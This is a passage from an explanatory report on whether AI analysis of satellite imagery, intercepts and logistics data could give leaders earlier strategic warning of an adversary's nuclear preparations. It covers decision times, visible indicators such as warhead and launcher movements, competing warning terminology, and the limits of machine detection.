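# AI and strategic warning of an adversary's nuclear preparations

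## What is strategic warning, and how does it differ from detecting missiles in flight?

Strategic warning is intelligence that an adversary may be preparing an attack, and it reaches leaders hours, days or longer before any launch. Tactical warning is the detection of an attack already under way, such as missiles in flight, and it leaves leaders minutes to decide. The United States built its systems for both during the Cold War, when planners feared a sudden Soviet strike with long-range missiles or bombers. Purpose-built satellites and radars supply tactical warning. Strategic warning comes from intelligence analysts, who study photographs of bases, intercepted communications, agents' reports and any other evidence that a military is departing from its routine.

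Governments now collect far more of this material than analysts can read. Artificial intelligence that sorts satellite images, intercepts and logistics records might pick out preparations sooner. Leaders who learn of preparations days ahead can call the other side, ask for more evidence or move their own forces to safety. But early notice can also frighten them. Many signs of preparation have innocent explanations, and a government that misreads them could attack a country that had no intention of attacking it.

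### The minutes after a launch

A long-range missile fired from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. A missile from a submarine close to the American coast might take half that. If the president wants to respond before the warheads land, the government has to do everything required within that time.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, describes how the United States detects a missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost immediately. Ground stations relay the data to three command centers: the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. If duty crews are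 confident enough that an attack is coming, they alert more senior people, who bring the president onto a secure conference call. About ten minutes after launch, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can pick up the missiles in mid-flight. This second detection matters because radar and infrared sensors rely on different physical principles, so a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other, but a president under pressure might decide before the radar data arrive.

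Sending and carrying out the order also takes time. The Pentagon center can transmit it about a minute after the president gives it. Crews of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which sit in silos on land, can fire as little as two minutes after they receive it, while submarine crews need about 15. Allowing for these steps, analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Knight-Boyle gives the same figure but takes it from the Research Service, so it isn't a separate estimate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, estimates two or three minutes at best, apparently because it allows more of the half hour for confirming that the attack is real. Ronald Reagan, in a passage Knight-Boyle quotes, remembered having six minutes "to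 decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

These limits matter most for launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an incoming attack and before it lands. A president who waits may lose the ICBMs in their silos, and perhaps parts of the command network that would carry a later order, but the missiles cannot be recalled once launched. The decision is less urgent if the country has survivable forces, meaning nuclear forces able to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Submarines on patrol are the main American example. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged that no adversary then posed a credible threat to these submarines. The ten minutes are therefore the time available for using the silo-based missiles before they come under attack. The United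 States could retaliate much later, as long as the command network still works.

Better sensors could hardly lengthen the ten minutes, because the missiles' flight time limits how much warning is possible. For a large attack on the United States, Chambers and colleagues concluded that "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes". They made an exception for a strike aimed at the president, who might be able to escape with a few extra minutes. They also noted that existing radars and satellites are poorly placed to track cruise missiles and maneuvering high-speed weapons, which could shorten the interval further. To give a president hours, warning has to come before the launch.

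### The days before a launch

Strategic warning relies on indicators, which are observable activities that are more likely if a state is preparing an attack than if it is not. An indicator can therefore be genuine without proving that an attack is being prepared. Chambers and colleagues give as examples the movement of an adversary's nuclear forces and the interception of its leaders' deliberations or orders. They add that analysts read such signs more easily when they already know the adversary's ordinary routine.

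Many indicators are traces of a change in alert level, which is the readiness of nuclear forces on a scale from peacetime routine to dispersed and ready to launch. The American force shows why such a change might be visible. On an ordinary day, only the ICBMs and the submarines on patrol can fire at very short notice. Bombers are not on alert and need time to get ready, and the government can bring more of the force to heightened readiness in a crisis. Raising readiness takes people, vehicles and messages, which an opponent can watch for. During the Cold War, American watch officers monitored Soviet forces daily for such signs and could spot departures from the normal pattern. Chambers and colleagues judged that both the capability and the habit had atrophied by 2019.

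Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the best recent example of evidence building up over time, although the attack was conventional. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple 2024) describes how the evidence accumulated. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead. Russian units then moved toward the border from the country's central and western military districts. On February 19, days before the first bombardment, the Russians set up field hospitals near the border, a costly step that makes little sense unless they expected casualties. The US government predicted the timing correctly, but the French and German governments were caught off guard because they did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

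That outcome is a reason to distinguish lead time from decision time. Lead time is the interval between a warning reaching leaders and the earliest moment the attack could begin. Decision time is the time leaders have to consult, verify and choose before events close off their options. An intelligence service can provide lead time, but whether that becomes decision time depends on whether leaders believe the warning. They can spend days of lead time arguing about it.

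The Yom Kippur War of 1973, which Copple examines at greater length, went badly for the defender. Israeli leaders counted on 48 hours of clear notice before any Egyptian attack. Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war with a bombing campaign, so Israel's chief of military intelligence had his people watch the airfields. But Egypt's planners had dropped the bombing campaign. They had also held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, until Israeli analysts came to treat a yearly surge of troops as normal. Israel began calling up its reserves on the morning of the attack, two days later than planned. Every list of indicators depends on assumptions about how the enemy will fight, and the enemy may know those assumptions. The enemy may also have spent years shaping the behavior that analysts treat as normal, in which case that baseline isn't neutral data.

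A nuclear attack could be harder to see coming than Russia's attack in 2022 or Egypt's in 1973. Both countries could hide what they planned to do with their armies, but not the armies themselves. A state whose missiles are already set to fire might need to move very little. Chambers and colleagues expected a state planning a nuclear strike to camouflage its preparations as far as it could, but thought it would probably still leave some usable signs.

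### One term, several meanings

The distinction between strategic and tactical warning looks simple enough. Official and expert usage is a muddle.

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 US Strategic Command document that the Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained under freedom-of-information law. The instruction defines strategic warning as a notification that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent, and says it may arrive "minutes, hours, days, or longer before the start of hostilities". One of Hayes's reviewers objected that "imminent" here covers both the detection of a missile attack, on a scale of minutes or tens of minutes, and a judgment, based mostly on non-technical signs, that a major attack is coming, on a scale of hours and days at least. The instruction also assigns strategic missile warning to a network whose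 official name begins "Integrated Tactical Warning".

The term "strategic warning" is confusing partly because "strategic" can describe either the attack, as in a strategic nuclear strike on a country's homeland, or how far ahead the warning comes. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, lean toward the first sense. They list ground radars, satellites and airborne detectors as the components of strategic warning, and give a missile launch or unusual activity in an adversary's military posture as examples of what it might detect.

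Copple divides warning into three grades. Strategic warning is high-level political and military evidence that an adversary is preparing for war. Operational warning, also called ambiguous warning, follows as military preparations become clearer. Tactical warning, also called unambiguous warning, comes in the final days before war, so "tactical" here refers to signs such as field hospitals in Russia, not missiles in flight. Copple doubts that planners can rely on tactical warning as much as they do. At one planning session she attended, US officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as unambiguous warning and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

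Proctor, then a research fellow at the National Intelligence University, reviewed decades of literature on warning in *The Warning Renaissance* (2024) and found "surprisingly little consensus" on what warning is. The most common distinction is between strategic and tactical warning, which Proctor traces to the Cold War problem of a sudden Soviet attack, but writers define the two terms differently. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst whose handbook remains a standard work, defined strategic warning as an assessment that the enemy has decided, or probably has decided, to use force. She treated how likely an attack was as a separate question from how soon it would come. Gentry and Gordon later defined strategic warning as warning given six months to two years ahead, which would exclude a warning given three days ahead. Others classify warnings by the rank of the person who receives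 them. Proctor proposes phasing out both terms and naming warnings by function, such as monitoring a known threat or supporting commanders in a fast-moving crisis.

The disagreement shows when one applies the different vocabularies to the same events:

| Usage | Forces mobilize, weeks ahead | Final preparations, days ahead | Missiles in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Command instruction, as Hayes reports it | Strategic | Strategic | Strategic or tactical |
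| Saltini and colleagues | Strategic | Strategic | Strategic |
| Copple | Operational | Tactical | No separate term |
| Chambers and colleagues | Pre-tactical | Pre-tactical | Tactical |
| Usage from here on | Strategic | Strategic | Tactical |

The last row uses the familiar terms and divides them at the launch. Proctor has a point that the terms are worn out, but the launch is a physical event that separates two problems with different limits. Before launch, the problem is to judge what an adversary intends, and days may be available. Once missiles have been launched, warning means determining whether they are real and where they are going, and no one can gain more time than the flight takes.

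The difference between strategic warning and missile detection matters when judging claims about AI. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to improve strategic warning through fusion, the combination of evidence from several kinds of source into one assessment. They expect fewer false positives, quicker confirmation of threats and better separation of real warheads from decoys. These improvements would be valuable, but most would take effect after a launch, when they could add seconds or minutes rather than the days of notice a reader might take "strategic warning" to mean. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, also discusses systems that detect and track launches. These systems are already partly automated, and Agahi suggests that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. None of these claims is evidence that software can recognize an attack while the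 adversary is still preparing it.

### The hope and the fear

The hope that machines could give leaders more time predates today's language models. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued that automation, properly used, could "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis" by processing information and passing on orders faster. They were discussing nuclear operations as a whole, and mostly older software that follows hand-written rules. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, a short article for the London institute Chatham House, comes closer to strategic warning. It suggests that using AI in early warning and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance could allow more time for decisions and so lower the risk of unintended escalation. Of these uses, intelligence and surveillance are the ones that might add hours or days.

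Messmer also warns that machine-learning systems need large amounts of training data, and there have been too few nuclear crises to provide much. A model trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Horowitz and colleagues add the risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output in place of their own judgment. They expected the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. This is worrying because those states also have the most reason to panic.

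The worst outcome of a false strategic warning would be preemption, striking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack. A false tactical warning can end when no missiles arrive, but a false strategic warning has no such deadline, because the activity detected, such as trucks moving, is real and only the explanation is wrong. Chambers and colleagues acknowledged the risk that the United States would "read too much into adversary actions", but considered it manageable. They reasoned that strategic warning is supposed to start planning and consultation, so a false one would do little harm. Yet in the same study they list an adversary's preparations for a nuclear strike among the events that could lead a president to consider using nuclear weapons promptly. Their reassurance therefore depends on leaders using the warning only to plan and consult, when they could also treat it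 as a reason to consider prompt nuclear use.

Horowitz and colleagues noted that machine learning might help a state find and track mobile missiles, and that this would aid counterforce, meaning attacks on an adversary's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. The country under observation cannot easily tell whether the observer is looking for signs of an attack or for targets.

Some scholars think such dangers may be partly self-correcting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that leaders who recognize the risks of AI will be more careful about where they rely on algorithms, including in early warning. There is little evidence for or against this idea.

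In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in June, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They now describe nuclear uses of AI as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on some, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. They also record modest diplomatic progress. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

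Strategic warning is a branch of intelligence analysis, so if AI comes to influence it, the tools may well arrive through the intelligence agencies, without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command. A promise to keep humans in control of the weapons would not prevent this, because it does not cover how those humans come to believe that an attack is coming.

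## What visible preparations would precede a nuclear attack?

The length of a strategic warning depends first on how much work the attacker's forces still have to do. A missile in a silo with its warhead attached and its crew on duty needs only an order, so there is almost nothing for satellites or intercepted signals to reveal before launch. They can reveal more when the warhead is in a depot far from its launcher, because guards, trucks and perhaps a train have to move it, and technicians have to fit it to the missile.

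Nuclear states keep some warheads ready to launch and others in storage. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the nine nuclear states had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert (reported in Odessa Journal, 2026). Governments could therefore fire more than a fifth of the world's usable warheads with hardly any visible preparation. Nearly three-fifths were in central storage, and crews would have to retrieve them before use.

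### The Soviet force in the early 1980s

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) gives an unusually detailed account of how ready Soviet nuclear forces were. The board, which advises the White House on intelligence, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government has since declassified part of its secret review.

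Silo-based missiles were the part of the Soviet force that could launch quickly. The board estimated that about 95 percent of them, carrying some 4,500 weapons, could be launched within several minutes. In exercises, some crews launched within three minutes of receiving the order, but they knew the order was coming, and the board thought crews could be much slower in a real surprise attack.

The rest of the Soviet force needed time to prepare. No bombers stood ready on the runway, and preparing a large number of them would probably have taken many hours, perhaps days. Only 15 to 18 percent of the ballistic missile submarines were on patrol or in transit, and those in port might have needed several days to reach full readiness. Shorter-range missile and artillery units would have had to leave their garrisons and receive nuclear warheads, which would have created a lot of supply traffic.

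American analysts could therefore have hoped for days of notice if Moscow readied its whole force, but for almost no notice if it fired only its silo missiles. Soviet planners had a reason not to fire the silo missiles alone, since bombers on the ground and submarines in port would have been easy targets for retaliation. They also expected a nuclear war to grow out of a political crisis and then a conventional war, which would leave several days to ready the whole force. But a war could have begun differently, and the silo missiles could have been fired without those days of preparation.

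Readiness could also improve with little visible change. Until 1980 the Soviet navy required its duty submarines to be able to fire within four hours of an order. It had cut that to three hours by October 1980 and to 20 minutes sometime between 1982 and 1985, changes that probably would not have shown in photographs of the submarines.

Other changes were easier to notice. The Soviet Union recalled reservists, lengthened military service, abolished many draft deferments and put new emphasis on civil defense exercises. It stopped sending soldiers to help with the harvest, a step it had last taken before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. No attack followed. A government makes many of the same preparations whether it fears an attack or plans one, and the board concluded that Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike. The KGB was watching for such a strike with its own list of 292 indicators.

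### Moving the warheads

The most specific sign of a coming nuclear attack is the movement of warheads toward the units that would fire them. Russia's non-strategic weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for a regional war, offer the best chance of seeing it. *Lock Them Up*, a 2017 study by Podvig and Serrat for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the likely procedure. A single directorate of the Russian defense ministry has custody of the warheads and runs 12 national depots and 34 smaller stores that serve military bases. Russia says that it keeps all its non-strategic warheads in central storage. In what Russian planners call a "threatening period", the directorate would move warheads to the base stores. In a genuine crisis, it could also send them straight to the launch units, where its mobile crews would arm the missiles in the field.

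Podvig told The Japan Times (2022) that satellites "or other means" would detect weapons leaving storage. According to the newspaper, this might provide hours or even days of warning.

The journey time depends on the base. Some base stores are several hundred kilometers from the national depot that supplies them. But *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) notes that the bomber base at Olenegorsk, in Russia's far northwest, is only 17 kilometers from a national depot. The bunker that serves Shaykovka, another bomber base, is about four kilometers from the airfield. If Russia had already stocked that bunker during an earlier period of tension, the weapons would have only those four kilometers left to travel.

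Observers who saw warheads moving could not tell from the movement alone whether it was preparation for an attack, an exercise or a signal, because the trucks, guards and warheads would be the same in each case. In February 2013, Russia reportedly transferred real nuclear weapons from national depots to base stores as an exercise. UNIDIR suggests that Russia might also make such a transfer as a signal in a confrontation well short of war.

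Commercial satellites have photographed a four-layer security perimeter, air defense mounds and a rail line added since 2023 to an old Soviet weapons depot near Asipovichy, Belarus. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December 2024 that his country was hosting dozens of Russian warheads. Yet *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of March 2026 there was no conclusive public evidence that any had been there. Governments have better satellites and their own spies, so they may know. Still, outside analysts could follow construction at the depot but could not tell whether warheads had arrived, which is a reason to treat Podvig's confidence with some care.

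NATO's preparations would be even less visible. The United States stores its nuclear bombs in Europe in vaults beneath the floors of individual aircraft shelters, up to four in each. A crew could bring a bomb up from the vault and load it without taking it outdoors. UNIDIR quotes the US Air Force as listing a smaller "overall intelligence signature" among the advantages of this arrangement.

### Moving the launchers

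Mobile missiles ride on heavy trucks, which leave their garrisons and scatter so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. Empty garages and convoys on forest roads are visible from above, if a satellite passes at the right time and someone examines the picture. But it is hard to know what is normal. Russia has given all its mobile ICBM divisions new missiles but hasn't enlarged every garrison to match, so some support vehicles stand outdoors under camouflage nets, and entire units have had to move onto temporary concrete lots. An analyst who didn't know about the building delays could mistake this for concealment or dispersal. Russia has also given at least five of these divisions a laser system, Peresvet, to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues think one of its purposes may be to blind spy satellites.

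Submarines are easy to count in port but hard to find at sea. One departure means little, because navies routinely rotate boats on patrol and send them out for tests, such as the one in July 2026 when a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific. Several boats leaving together, including some that were not due to sail, would be the warning sign. Russia has 13 ballistic missile submarines and usually has about two of them under repair, so even if it sent out every available boat, only about eleven would be at sea.

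Bombers ought to be a good source of warning because Russia does not normally keep nuclear weapons on them, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that arming them would take hours or days. About 200 bomber weapons may be at two air bases, Engels and Ukrainka, and several hundred more are probably in central storage.

The war in Ukraine has made much of this evidence less reliable. Russian bombers have repeatedly fired the conventional Kh-101 cruise missile at Ukraine, and loading it must look much like loading its nuclear version, the Kh-102. The convoy from the warhead store would be a better clue than activity beside the aircraft. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers at two bases. Russia has since gathered most of its remaining Tu-95s at Ukrainka, in the far east of the country, and dispersed its newer Tu-160s. It probably dispersed them because of the drone threat,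 though an analyst might once have read the move as preparation for nuclear war.

Western forces create the same confusion for Russian analysts. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board learned that during a NATO exercise in 1983 some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

### Leaders, communications and armies

A leader who expects nuclear retaliation has good reason to move somewhere safer before attacking. The Soviet Union had built numerous hardened command posts under and around Moscow for this purpose. Agents and intercepted conversations are more likely than satellites to reveal such a move, and the warning could be very short. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board expected that, in a surprise American attack, Soviet leaders near the Kremlin would have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond, and would be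 on their way to a bunker during that time. Leaders planning a surprise attack of their own could also wait until the last few minutes to leave. Leaders also go underground for drills or because they fear being attacked.

Before an attack, units might send more messages, use unfamiliar channels or fall silent. Intercepting the launch order would give almost no warning, because it would reach crews quickly over networks that the Soviet Union had already automated. Earlier traffic, such as messages among the units that guard and transport warheads, would be more useful, but exercises generate it too. In 2019 Russia's Western Military District announced that it had practiced "electronic launches" of a nuclear-capable cruise missile near St. Petersburg, in which no missile left its launcher.

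A conventional war would make communications still harder to interpret. Hersman, Younis and colleagues (2020) note in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that many satellites and communication links now serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If one side attacks such a system to win a conventional battle, the other may think the attack is meant to blind it before a nuclear strike.

Conventional mobilization is the largest of these preparations and usually the earliest. It was visible for months before the invasion of Ukraine. It is also the least specific, because it suggests that a war may be coming but gives little indication of whether the war will be nuclear. Nearly every Russian non-strategic launcher is dual-capable, meaning it can fire nuclear or conventional warheads. Iskander missile trucks moving toward a front might be there for conventional strikes like those they have carried out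 in Ukraine. Russia's large Zapad exercises have combined wartime-scale troop movements with simulated nuclear strikes.

| Preparation | What could reveal it | Roughly how long before use | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving warheads from storage to launch units | Satellite images of depots, roads and railways; intercepts; agents | Hours to days; less if warheads are already near the base | Exercises with real or dummy warheads; maintenance; political signaling |
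| Dispersing mobile missiles | Satellite images; intercepts | Hours to days; none for launchers already in the field | Training; crowded garrisons; protection against a feared attack |
| Sending submarines to sea | Satellite images of ports; underwater sensors | Up to several days for boats in port; none for those on patrol | Patrol rotation; missile tests; exercises |
| Loading bombers | Satellite images of air bases; intercepts; agents | Hours to days | Conventional bombing; drills with dummy weapons |
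| Relocating leaders | Agents; intercepts | Possibly only minutes | Drills; fear of attack |
| Changing communications patterns | Intercepts | Minutes to days | Exercises; new equipment; damage in a conventional war |
| Conventional mobilization | Satellite images; logistics data; public reports | Weeks to months | Exercises; a conventional war; defensive precautions |

The times for warheads, bombers and submarines come from published estimates. Those for mobile missiles, leaders and communications are inferred from how such forces work. A determined attacker could shorten all of these times.

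### How the visible period is changing

The period of visible preparation has hardly changed since the 1980s for Russia's long-range missiles. Russia keeps the missiles in its silos and on its submarines armed and ready to launch within minutes. A change would matter most for its non-strategic warheads. In December 2024 President Putin said it was important to keep non-strategic nuclear forces "on constant alert". He may have meant only the launchers, which need not have warheads on them, or the warheads too. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally mounts these warheads on their launchers. If it began to, the period of visible preparation could shrink from hours or days to minutes.

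The depot in Belarus could shorten the period of visible preparation. Russia would probably deliver warheads there by rail, and that journey might be visible. Once delivered, the warheads would be only about 10 kilometers from the garrison that houses the Iskander launchers. Observers would have their best chance of warning on the day of delivery, perhaps years before anyone planned to use the weapons.

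At Engels, the visible period of preparation may instead lengthen. Russia began modernizing one of the base's two nuclear bunkers in 2018 but then stalled or gave up, and it has moved most of its bombers away because of Ukrainian drones. If it stores fewer warheads beside the runway as a result, crews will have to bring them from farther away before an attack.

Russia's exercises make signs of nuclear preparation harder to interpret. American officials said several times that, despite Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, they had seen few changes in how it operated its nuclear forces, which suggested that the threats were mostly talk. Then, between May and July 2024, Russia held three televised exercises for its non-strategic forces, with simulated warhead transports, Iskander launchers and bombers. The next real warhead transport will take as long as it would have before,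 but analysts will also have to rule out an exercise.

China is moving from a nuclear force that would need a good deal of visible preparation before an attack toward one that might need very little. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 620 warheads and believe that it stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. Some American officials have told them that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, though nobody has confirmed this, and a few land-based missiles may receive warheads during exercises. Apart from these possible exceptions, China would have to deliver warheads to its launchers before it could carry out a nuclear attack today.

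The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. In its December 2025 report to Congress, it judged that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos at three new fields. It considers these missiles "very likely intended to support" an early warning counterstrike, which resembles launch on warning (Breaking Defense, 2025). The system that would trigger this counterstrike uses satellites that can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*).

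A counterstrike that fast is impossible if the warheads are stored in a depot away from the missiles. China must therefore intend to put warheads on at least some silo missiles, either permanently or when a crisis begins. If it does so permanently, warhead deliveries, the most specific sign of preparation, will no longer precede the launch of those missiles. If it waits for a crisis, the deliveries will still be visible, but they will happen when American leaders are already most inclined to expect an attack.

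It is unclear how far this has gone. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count of Chinese warheads only by assigning as many as 160 to the new silos, although those warheads could still be in storage. They also think Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers makes it unlikely that the military would hold warheads in normal times. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that an official Chinese paper of November 2025 repeated the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise concerns China's intentions, but a force built to launch on warning of an attack could also launch first.

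Korda says his team at the Federation of American Scientists regularly checks commercial satellite images of the three silo fields and has not found enough evidence to confirm that China loaded the silos. The Pentagon may have learned of the loading from agents or intercepts instead. If China could load more than 100 ICBMs without leaving clear evidence in those images, warheads would be even harder to track because they are much smaller.

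North Korea's solid-fuel missiles also shorten the period of visible preparation. Crews have to fuel many liquid-fuel missiles shortly before launch, and the tankers and people around the launcher can reveal the preparations. A solid-fuel missile leaves the factory with its propellant inside, so it doesn't need fueling before launch. Kristensen and colleagues think the Hwasong-11, a solid-fuel missile that North Korea has also supplied to Russia, very likely has a nuclear role in North Korea's own forces. If North Korea stores its warheads separately, their delivery to the missiles might still be visible, but public information on its forces is too scarce to say how much time that would provide.

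### Which attacks could give hours or days of warning

Useful warning is most likely before a Russian attack with non-strategic weapons during a war in Europe. As long as the warheads remain in the national depots, Russia would have to move them first, and Western governments already know which depots to watch. A large attack using every part of a nuclear force would also require many visible preparations, because crews would have to arm bombers and submarines in port would have to sail. For now, most Chinese nuclear attacks would probably involve visible preparations too. However, the estimates of hours or days of warning assume that someone notices the preparations as soon as they begin. Moving a handful of warheads at night to an airfield close to their depot might give far less warning.

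A surprise attack by silo-based missiles and submarines already on patrol could come with no visible preparation. Russia has about 892 warheads on its land-based ballistic missiles and 704 on its submarines. Not all of these are ready at any one time, but an attack would need only some of them. The only advance evidence might be a conversation among a few people. Putin, his defense minister and the chief of the general staff are believed to be the only people with the briefcases that can authorize a launch. An agent or an intercept might reveal such a conversation, but better analysis of satellite images would not.

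Leaders can therefore take some comfort from quiet depots and full harbors, but cannot treat them as proof of safety. An attacker that makes no preparations leaves much of its own force exposed to retaliation. A state with enough missiles on alert might accept that risk for the sake of surprise, and might be more willing to do so if it knew that its opponent relied on visible preparations for warning.

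Visible preparations are also harder to interpret in a long crisis. If both sides disperse their missiles, arm their bombers and send their submarines to sea in the first few days as a precaution, most of the indicators in the table will be present for as long as the crisis lasts. Either side can then attack on the tenth day with no more visible preparation than on the fourth, so leaders cannot tell from the initial warning when, or whether, an attack is coming.

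## How does machine analysis turn these signs into a warning?

A convoy leaving a warhead depot becomes a warning only after someone has photographed it, recognized it, compared it with what usually happens there, checked it against other evidence and told a leader. Each step takes time, and the preparations continue in the meantime. Machine analysis can cut some steps from hours to minutes but barely affects others, so its benefit depends on which steps take the most time.

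An imaginary case makes the steps easier to follow. One evening, six covered trucks drive out of the gate of a warhead depot.

### Taking the picture

A satellite has to pass overhead before there is anything to analyze. Most imaging satellites fly in low orbits, and each sees a given place for only a few minutes at a time. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) uses pictures from Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph places almost daily at about three meters per pixel. A large missile truck would fill only a handful of those pixels. Governments have sharper satellites, but ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud or darkness. Radar satellites can, although their pictures are harder to read. If the six trucks leave just after a pass, nobody may notice until the next one.

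Software can help decide where to point the satellites. In the United States, this is largely the job of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery for the armed forces and the intelligence services. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA's overview of its programs, describes a planned service that would continuously offer the agency's collection managers options based on the satellites' orbits, standing needs and new events. If an intercepted message suggested activity at the depot, such a service could propose sending the next available satellite to look, though it could not make that satellite arrive sooner.

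The satellite then sends its data to a ground station. NGA has set up regional data-processing hubs closer to the forces that use its products, according to *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (2026), a statement to Congress by the agency's deputy director. The hubs are meant to shorten the time between collection and analysis.

### Recognizing the trucks

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers. An image classifier turns those numbers into a score for each category it covers, such as 0.97 for "missile site" and 0.03 for "other". Developers start with pictures that people have labeled, and a training procedure adjusts millions of the classifier's internal settings until its scores match the labels. An object detector works in a similar way but also marks where each object is. For the imaginary depot, it might draw six boxes on the picture of the road outside the gate, each labeled "heavy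 truck" with a score.

A score of 0.97 means that the object closely resembles the training pictures with that label. It is not the probability of an attack, and it does not establish that the trucks are carrying warheads.

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) best shows how much time machine analysis can save. The researchers used a neural network to search about 88,640 square kilometers of southeastern China for air-defense bases, which usually have four to six launch pads arranged in a ring. They had only 94 pictures of such sites from other parts of China, so they rotated, flipped and shifted the pictures to make nearly 900,000 training examples. They then cut the search area into 19.7 million overlapping squares and ran the trained network over them.

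The network flagged 9,278 squares. A second program grouped neighboring flags into 2,079 candidate sites and ranked them. Four people with no experience of analyzing satellite images then reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes. Three analysts with more experience had needed about 60 hours each to search the same area without the machine. The two groups were nearly equally accurate, scoring about 90 percent on a measure that combines the share of real sites found with the share of reported sites that were real.

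The 42-minute figure excludes about 13 hours of computing. With that included, the machine-assisted search took about 14 hours, making it roughly four times as fast as the unaided search, not more than 80 times. The team used only four graphics processors and could have shortened the computing time by buying more.

The search also depended on human reviewers, because more than 99 percent of the machine's candidates were wrong. The network had classified 98 percent of its labeled test pictures correctly, but the area contained only 16 known sites. When the target is this rare, even a small error rate over millions of squares produces far more false alarms than discoveries.

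Marcum and colleagues also had an easier task than strategic warning, because they were looking for launch pads, which stay in place for years. Launchers move between sites, go on exercises or sit in sheds. The team found that a single picture often could not show whether a site was in use, which is the important question for warning.

Two systems from 2020 extended this work. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020) describes combining the results of separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of launchers to find whole sites. Detecting launchers is closer to what warning requires, because they can appear or disappear overnight. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) reports a two-hour search of 119,000 square kilometers for fracking wells and a 12-hour search of high-resolution images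 for aircraft across Crimea. GATR's detectors found more than 90 percent of the objects in tests. Search speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, so with enough hardware, computing need no longer cause serious delay.

Recognition is still difficult when the targets are unfamiliar. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage. The footage came from drones and ground cameras, not satellites, and showed people and vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks, sometimes partly hidden by trees or rain. None of the detectors had been trained on military images. The best reached an average precision of nearly 30 percent, where 100 percent would mean correctly locating every object with no false detections.

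The scoring was fairly lenient, because the researchers accepted "vehicle" as a correct label for a tank. Additional training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved results on aerial views, but every model still struggled with small objects seen from above. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that good performance still requires training on military images.

Intelligence agencies have such images, so their systems should do much better than these. NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labeling data. But an agency can only label what a satellite has already photographed, and it may have thousands of pictures of parked launchers but far fewer of warhead convoys.

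### Deciding what is unusual

Six trucks leaving a depot might be routine for a Thursday, so the next step is to compare the observation with normal activity, which analysts call the pattern of life. In the simplest version, software counts the trucks each evening for a year and flags any count far outside the usual range. This method, called anomaly detection, scores how unusual the activity is but does not explain why it changed.

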